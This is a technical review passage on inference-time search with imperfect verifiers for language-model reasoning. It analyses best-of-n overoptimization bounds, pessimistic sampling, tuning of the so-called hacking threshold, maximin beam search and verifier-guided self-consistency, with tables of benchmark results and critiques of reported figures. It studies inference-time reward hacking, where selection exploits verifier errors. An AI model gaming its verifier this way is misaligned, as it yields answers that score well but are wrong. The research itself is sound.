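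A software error can make a verifier look robust. When Shihab and Afrin tried to audit a Skywork PRM, their software misread its output and recorded a score change of zero for every edit, which looked exactly like perfect robustness. They discarded the run.

Both audits show that overrated solutions exist, but neither measures how often an ordinary generator writes them, which is the more important gap for search. A weakness that appears once in a million samples would almost never affect a search at n = 100, while a milder one that appears in every tenth sample could decide the result. The audits also compare each edited solution only with its original, but in a search the edited solution would have to outscore every correct candidate in the pool.

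### An exact final check

A proof checker such as Lean's rules out false positives at the last step, but a proof search also involves choosing which failed attempts to work on further, and a learned verifier can choose badly. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, tested a system that separates checking proofs from choosing which failures to pursue. The generator writes a complete proof, and if Lean rejects it, the system adds the proof and its error messages to a tree of failed attempts. At each turn, the system either starts a new proof or uses the generator to repair a failed one.

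The simplest version chooses among these options at random. The guided version scores them with a learned value function V and picks each one with probability proportional to $e^{V}$. The researchers trained V on pairs of options. They ranked later attempts above earlier ones in repair sequences that succeeded, and ranked starting afresh above any failed attempt outside such a sequence. The second rule introduces error because it also lowers the scores of proofs that the generator could have repaired if the search had returned to them.

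Two generators were trained to repair proofs, Kimina with 8 billion parameters and Goedel with 32 billion. The table gives the number of theorems proved on PutnamBench, a set of 660 university competition problems.

| Attempts per theorem | Kimina, random | Kimina, guided | Goedel, random | Goedel, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17 | 20 | 63 | 63 |
| 128 | 20 | 23 | 80 | 82 |
| 256 | 21 | 25 | 104 | 110 |

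Guided search never did worse than random search here. On three other benchmarks, it did better in four comparisons, tied in one and proved one fewer theorem in another. Guidance added much less than repair did. The original Goedel model proved 41 theorems with 256 independent attempts. Training it to repair proofs and choosing among the failures at random added 63, and choosing them with the value function added 6 more. Guidance seems to have helped Goedel most on hard problems. Of 38 high-school competition problems that the original model could not solve in 64 attempts, guided search solved 10 and random search solved 7.

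Because the search ends at the first proof that Lean accepts, a bad value function cannot turn a success into a failure, but it can use up the budget. Li and colleagues point out that their rule gives every option some chance of selection, so the search will eventually try them all, but this can take a long time. Suppose the tree contains 21 failed proofs, of which 20 are dead ends and one could lead to a valid proof, and V scores the useful one 5 points below the rest. The system then picks the useful one about once in 3,000 attempts. If the tree stays the same size, the system has an 8% chance of trying it at least once in a budget of 256 attempts, whereas random choice would reach it after about 21 attempts on average.

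## Trials of search rules that rely less on the top score

A system can keep an imperfect verifier but rely less on its highest scores. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues draws fewer answers, the random selection of Yu and colleagues sometimes keeps lower-scoring prefixes, and DORA gives near-copies fewer rollouts. Researchers have proposed several other rules, some for choosing among complete answers and some for steering a search. All of these rules risk losing accuracy when the verifier is good.

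### Rare errors in large pools

Best-of-n can usually return a worthless answer even when the verifier scores almost every answer correctly. Suppose true quality lies between 0 and 1, and the verifier scores everything correctly except one worthless answer, which alone gets the top score of 1. If the generator writes that answer with probability 1/400, the verifier's mean squared error is only 1/400. Yet best-of-400 samples the worthless answer, and therefore returns it, 63% of the time. With 2,000 samples, this happens 99% of the time.

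Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this kind of failure into a general bound. Let ε be the square root of the verifier's mean squared error over the generator's answers, which is 0.05 in the example. Best-of-n has n chances to draw any given answer, so it returns that answer at most n times as often as the generator writes it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the verifier's average error on the returned answer is then at most √n·ε. For large enough n, the loss of true quality compared with an ideal generator is at most a constant times

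$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon .$$

Here R is the highest possible quality, and C measures how rarely the generator produces the ideal generator's answers. As n grows, the first term, which covers the risk that the pool contains nothing good, shrinks, while the second, which covers the verifier's errors, grows. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every n, some verifier makes the second term unavoidable, apart from logarithmic factors. This is a worst case, since with some verifiers the quality of best-of-n's answers never declines as n grows.

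C is the average, over the ideal generator's answers, of each answer's probability under the ideal generator divided by its probability under the real one. Huang and colleagues call this average "coverage", but it is not the share of problems with at least one correct answer. If the ideal generator writes only the real generator's correct answers, in the same proportions, then C = 1/p, where p is the chance that one sample from the real generator is correct.

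For any selection rule, some verifier with error ε causes a loss of at least ¼√C·ε, where C depends on the generator. This minimum is five times as high for a generator that is right once in 400 attempts as for one that is right once in 16, and drawing more samples cannot lower it.

Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n's guarantee is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, so making the verifier's error a thousand times smaller improves the guarantee only a hundredfold. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible guarantee if the ideal generator never raises any answer's probability by a factor much larger than C. Problems marked right or wrong meet this condition, because the factor is 1/p for every correct answer.

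### Pessimistic sampling

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, *InferenceTimePessimism*, limits how much more likely selection can make any answer. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, r − λ)/β over these answers equals 1, where r is an answer's score. The parameter β sets the degree of caution, and a larger β lowers the cutoff.
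3. Draw up to N more answers, and accept each with probability max(0, r − λ)/(R − λ).
4. Return the first accepted answer. If the rule accepts none, return one further answer without selection.

An answer with score r above the cutoff ends up (r − λ)/β times as likely as it was under the generator. That factor cannot exceed (R − λ)/β, however large N is, whereas under best-of-n it can reach n. Once N is larger than about R/β times a logarithmic factor, the guaranteed loss is at most a constant times

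$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

which does not depend on N. Choosing β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C·ε, the same order as the unavoidable minimum. In practice nobody knows C or ε exactly, so an engineer has to tune β. Accuracy can also still fall as N grows if it starts out above the guaranteed level.

To illustrate the effect of β, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a sound verifier, an answer that scores u is correct with probability u. With a flawed one, the probability is $u-u^{21}$, which rises to 82% at a score of 0.86 and then falls to zero at a score of 1. The table gives exact accuracies, assuming unlimited samples for the pessimistic rule.

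| Rule | Flawed verifier | Sound verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 45% | 50% |
| Best-of-5 | 64% | 83% |
| Best-of-100 | 16% | 99% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 2% | 99.9% |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.1 | 67% | 85% |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.02 | 58% | 93% |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.001 | 24% | 99% |

With the flawed verifier, β = 0.1 does slightly better than best-of-n at any n, and more samples don't lower its accuracy. But β = 0.001 gives 24% accuracy, which is worse than taking a single answer. The rule stops accuracy from falling further, but a badly chosen β can leave it very low. With the sound verifier, the cautious setting stays at 85% however much computation the system has, while best-of-100 reaches 99%.

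### What pessimism gained and lost

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, 512 MATH problems, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. For each question they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew subsets of 8,192. The next table shows the results for one generator, Mistral 7B, with four reward models of increasing size. The figures are changes relative to the accuracy of a single answer, so +100% means accuracy doubled.

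| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma, 2B | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama, 3B | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The same pattern holds across all four tabulated generators. With the two smaller reward models, the pessimistic rule scored higher in 20 of 22 comparisons, with one tie. With the two larger ones, best-of-n scored higher in 14 of 22, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. With the OpenAssistant model, best-of-n did worse than a single answer in 9 of 11 comparisons, and the pessimistic rule did so in 3. With ArmoRM on GSM8K, Mistral's gain was about a sixth smaller under the pessimistic rule than under best-of-n.

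The comparison also favours pessimism, because the team used the best β but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well tuned, as their theory predicts for problems marked right or wrong. So the trial shows that the rule protects against too large a pool, but not that it raises the best accuracy best-of-n can reach.

### Tuning the amount of selection

If best-of-n works well up to some n, a simpler remedy is to find that n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the best setting the *hacking threshold* and estimate it with an algorithm called *HedgeTune*. The algorithm needs a set of answers that have both a verifier score and a true score.

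Such a set is enough because changing n only changes how heavily best-of-n weights each part of the score range. Let r(u) be the average true quality of answers that outscore a share u of the generator's answers. Since u has density $nu^{n-1}$ for the winner, the expected true quality is

$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du .$$

An engineer can therefore estimate r(u) once and compute the whole curve without running best-of-n at each n. The slope is zero where

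$$\int_0^1 r(u)\left(\frac1n+\log u\right)u^{n-1}\,du=0 .$$

For the flawed verifier in the example, the solution is n = √21, or about 4.6, and the best whole number is 5.

HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. In *soft best-of-n*, the system draws n answers and chooses one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where r is the verifier's score. A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large λ turns it back into best-of-n. In *Best-of-Poisson*, the system draws a random number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 answers and returns the one with the highest score. Its only parameter, μ, can vary continuously, and Khalaf and colleagues show that the method comes very close to the best possible trade-off between the verifier's score and KL divergence from the generator.

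That trade-off concerns the verifier's score, not true quality. Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with a randomly chosen n, so its expected true quality is an average over different values of n. It makes tuning smoother, but its expected true quality cannot exceed that of best-of-n at the best n.

A threshold is easy to find if the curve has only one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of true quality, true quality either moves in only one direction or turns exactly once. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose answers are correct only if they rank between 0.9 and 0.999 or above 0.99999. Best-of-n is then right 10% of the time at n = 1, 95% at n = 50, 10% again at n = 10,000, and almost always at n = 1,000,000. The conclusion holds if r(u) has at most one turning point, as with Gaussian scores. Otherwise, a tuning method that looks for a single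 peak may stop at the wrong one.

In the paper's demonstration, true quality under plain best-of-n rises and then collapses, and HedgeTune finds the threshold for all three methods. If the verifier is good, the estimated curve keeps rising and HedgeTune selects the largest available budget, so the precaution adds little burden beyond the labelling. The more serious limitation is that a new question has no true scores. The system therefore has to reuse a threshold from other questions, but the best n varied widely between problems in the experiments of Yano and colleagues.

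*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how cautious the search is based on the tail of the scores. The pooled scores do not show whether the answers in the tail are right or wrong, a problem that Yano and colleagues raised and that any rule of this kind faces.

### Maximin search on near-duplicates

Limiting the number of samples does not solve the problem of shared errors in a guided search, where a few rewordings of one overrated opening can fill the beam. The maximin search of Joo and Klabjan keeps the set of m prefixes that maximizes

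$$s^\top q-B\sqrt{q^\top K q}.$$

Here, s lists the scores, q has a 1 for each prefix the search keeps and a 0 for each it drops, and K holds the pairwise similarities. The subtracted term is the largest total error the kept prefixes could have, on a scale set by B.

Suppose the search in the cookie problem can keep two of three candidate prefixes. The wrong opening "4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies" scores 0.70, a reworded copy of it scores 0.68, and the correct opening "8 dozen" scores 0.55. The two wrong openings have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the correct one.

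| Kept prefixes | Sum of scores | √(qᵀKq) | Objective, B = 0.1 | Objective, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong openings | 1.38 | 1.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| Best wrong opening and correct opening | 1.25 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 0.51 |

Ordinary beam search keeps both wrong openings, and so does maximin search at B = 0.1. Above B = 0.28, the penalty on the two similar openings outweighs their lead of 0.13, and the search keeps the correct opening. If the verifier had been right and the two similar openings had been the correct ones, the same rule would have replaced one of them with a wrong one. The search would still have a correct opening, but half of its next samples would extend the wrong one.

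The full procedure has five steps:

1. The generator writes four continuations of each kept prefix, and the PRM scores them.
2. The search compares the PRM's internal representations of the candidates to obtain K. It measures similarity relative to the current pool, so two candidates at the typical distance always have a similarity of 0.61.
3. It estimates B from how much the PRM's step scores vary within each solution. This needs no labels, though labelled examples would allow a more direct estimate.
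4. It looks for the best set. There are about 490 trillion ways to keep 16 of 64 candidates, so the search replaces the square root with a series of simpler problems, solves each approximately, and then improves the result by swapping prefixes in and out.
5. It extends the kept prefixes and repeats the process.

Choosing the sets adds only about 0.3% to the running time at a budget of 16.

### Sixteen settings

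Joo and Klabjan tested two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. They ran each generator on four benchmarks with budgets of 16 and 64 candidates, for a total of 16 settings. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Beam" is ordinary PRM-guided beam search.

| Generator and benchmark | Best-of-16 | Beam, 16 | Maximin, 16 | Best-of-64 | Beam, 64 | Maximin, 64 |
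|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi, MATH | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Phi, AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
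| Phi, AIME 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

Maximin search had the highest accuracy of all the methods tested in ten settings and tied for the highest in four. It did worse than another method in two settings, both with Phi. On GSM8K at a budget of 64, ordinary PRM-guided search was 0.2 points ahead. On AIME 2025 at a budget of 16, a beam search that uses the generator's probabilities instead of the PRM scored 6.7%, compared with 2.2% for maximin search.

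The paper's headline gain of 17–35% over ordinary PRM-guided search must be relative, because the average gain for each generator and budget is between 1.3 and 4.0 percentage points. However, the accuracies in the paper's table give average relative gains of 3% to 28%, not 17–35%. Some AIME figures in the text also differ from those in the table. Most of the relative gain comes from AIME exams of 30 questions, where two or three more correct answers can nearly double a score. On GSM8K and MATH alone, the average gain is 1.9 points, or 2.5% in relative terms.

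Ordinary PRM-guided search improved in all eight cases when the budget rose from 16 to 64, so the trial did not include a budget at which that search was overoptimizing. It therefore cannot show that maximin search prevents a decline. Maximin search's lead on GSM8K and MATH was also about the same at both budgets, whereas a remedy for overoptimization should help more as the search widens.

The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. At a standard deviation of 1.0, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. At 3.0, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. The paper gives ordinary search's noise-free accuracy as both 76% and 71%, and the losses above fit the lower figure. Because the noise was independent for each candidate, this test does not cover the shared errors they designed the penalty to address.

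On the same problems, fixing B at 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gave accuracies of 71%, 78%, 77% and 74%, respectively, compared with 79% for the automatic estimate. Each percentage point is one problem, so the two middle values and the automatic estimate are practically equal, but the smallest and largest penalties seem to do worse.

### Accepting steps at random

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, avoid ranking prefixes against each other at all. Their method, VGSC, builds each solution separately and uses two verifiers, a PRM that scores the latest step (V) and an outcome value model that scores the solution so far (Q). The method works as follows:

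1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. The system accepts it with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where α sets how far to trust the verifiers.
3. After a rejection, the generator proposes another step, up to five in all. If the system rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to w/(1 − w), where w is the acceptance probability.
4. The process repeats until the solution is complete.
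5. The system writes five solutions in this way and returns the most common answer.

Suppose one proposed step has V = 0.9 and Q = 0.7, and another is a true but useless remark with V = 1 and Q = 0.5. At α = 1, their acceptance probabilities are 0.63 and 0.5, so the useful step has only a small advantage. At α = 10, the useful step is ten times as likely to be accepted as the remark, but its acceptance probability is only 1%, so the system usually rejects all five proposals and chooses among them in step 3. The system rejected all five at 46% of steps with α = 1 and 67% with α = 10.

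The method assumes that both verifiers give roughly correct probabilities. If they do, α = 1 approximates sampling only from the generator's correct solutions. A larger α favours high scores more strongly but magnifies errors in them. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that if the logarithm of a solution's score is off by at most δ, the error changes the target distribution by at most tanh(αδ/2). For scores within about 10% of the right value, that limit is 5% at α = 1 and 46% at α = 10.

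The tests of VGSC used MATH, OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics), ScienceQA, CommonsenseQA and a set of logic puzzles. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 7-billion-parameter verifiers.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by V | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search on V, top answer | 46.0% | 19,837 |
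| Beam search on V, with a vote | 57.0% | 19,911 |
| Beam search on Q, with a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 59.5% | 10,138 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search on V did worse than a single answer despite generating 34 times as much text. In one published example of how this can happen, the problem is to find how many terms can be prime in a sequence where each term's exponent is twice the previous exponent plus one. The search listed the exponents one by one, up to the 21st, and the PRM gave each step a score of 1.000. Every step was correct, but the search never reached the argument needed to solve the problem.

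Part of VGSC's lead comes from having two verifiers. Beam search reached 60.8% when it used both V and Q, with a vote at the end. The random acceptance rule therefore accounts for about 2 points at α = 10 and about 1 point at α = 5. VGSC is also estimated to need a third more computation at α = 10 than beam search on Q, even if the two verifiers share most of their layers.

The results for other models are weaker. With Llama 3.2 3B, VGSC's best setting scored 63.3%, against 61.1% for beam search on Q with a vote, but it generated more than twice as many tokens. With Gemma 3 4B, VGSC scored about the same as a weighted vote (70.4% against 70.2%). With Qwen and a much smaller verifier, it scored 56.2%, against 55.5% for a plain majority vote of 25 answers.

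Cautious search did not visibly lower accuracy where the verifier was good. On MATH, the source of the PRM's training problems, VGSC at α = 10 scored 81.1%, compared with 80.5% for the weighted vote and 80.1% for beam search on Q.

### Larger budgets and corrupted scores

Fadeeva and colleagues also raised the number of solutions and the number of candidates per step together from 1 to 8, on 100 questions each from MATH, OlympiadBench and ScienceQA. On MATH, beam search remained competitive. On the other two sets, which differ from the PRM's training problems, its accuracy fell as the budget grew. With V as the score, the decline began at a width of about 5 on OlympiadBench and about 3 on ScienceQA. VGSC stayed among the best methods at nearly every budget.

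Diversity probably explains part of the difference. Beam search on V produced at least one correct solution for 43 of 100 OlympiadBench questions, plain sampling for 46, and VGSC at α = 5 for 52. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the wording of the solutions varied, beam search scored 0.18, VGSC 0.44 and plain sampling 0.55.

In a separate test on the same questions, they corrupted the verifiers' scores by converting each one to log-odds, adding Gaussian noise, and converting it back to a probability. For methods that use both V and Q, they corrupted both. Accuracy generally fell as the noise grew, by amounts that varied between benchmarks. VGSC's accuracy was relatively stable, most clearly on ScienceQA, where beam search lost considerably more.

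Noise of this kind tends to cancel out over many steps and solutions, but a systematic mistake does not. One ScienceQA question asks whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. The PRM gave higher scores to solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning, and VGSC returned the wrong answer, while a plain majority vote was right. Writing the five solutions separately did not help because the same PRM scored each of them wrongly.

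### Labels, shared errors and budgets

The rules differ in the data they need, the errors they address and the conditions of their trials.

| Rule | Labelled data for tuning | Errors shared by similar candidates | Trial where the plain method declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic sampling | Yes, to choose β | Partly, by limiting the weight of rare answers | Yes |
| HedgeTune | Yes, true scores for a set of answers | No separate treatment | Yes |
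| Maximin search | No | Yes, through the similarity penalty | No |
| VGSC | Yes, to train Q and choose α | No | Yes, on two of three benchmarks |

Pessimistic sampling gives some protection against shared errors because its limit applies to groups of answers as well as to single ones. At β = 0.02 in the worked example, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the generator, so a group of overrated answers that makes up 1% of the generator's output can make up at most 10% of what the rule returns. If the group makes up 20% of the generator's output, the limit gives no protection.

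Most of the labelling for VGSC goes into training Q, which requires sampled endings for many partial solutions to problems with known answers. The best value of α is uncertain, because the paper recommends 10 to 20 in one place but reports elsewhere that accuracy usually peaked at 3 to 5.

Maximin search needs the least data and is the only rule here that directly targets shared errors, but its trial did not include a case where the accuracy of ordinary search declines. The OlympiadBench and ScienceQA experiments would provide such a case, because beam search in them starts to lose accuracy at widths of only 3 to 5.
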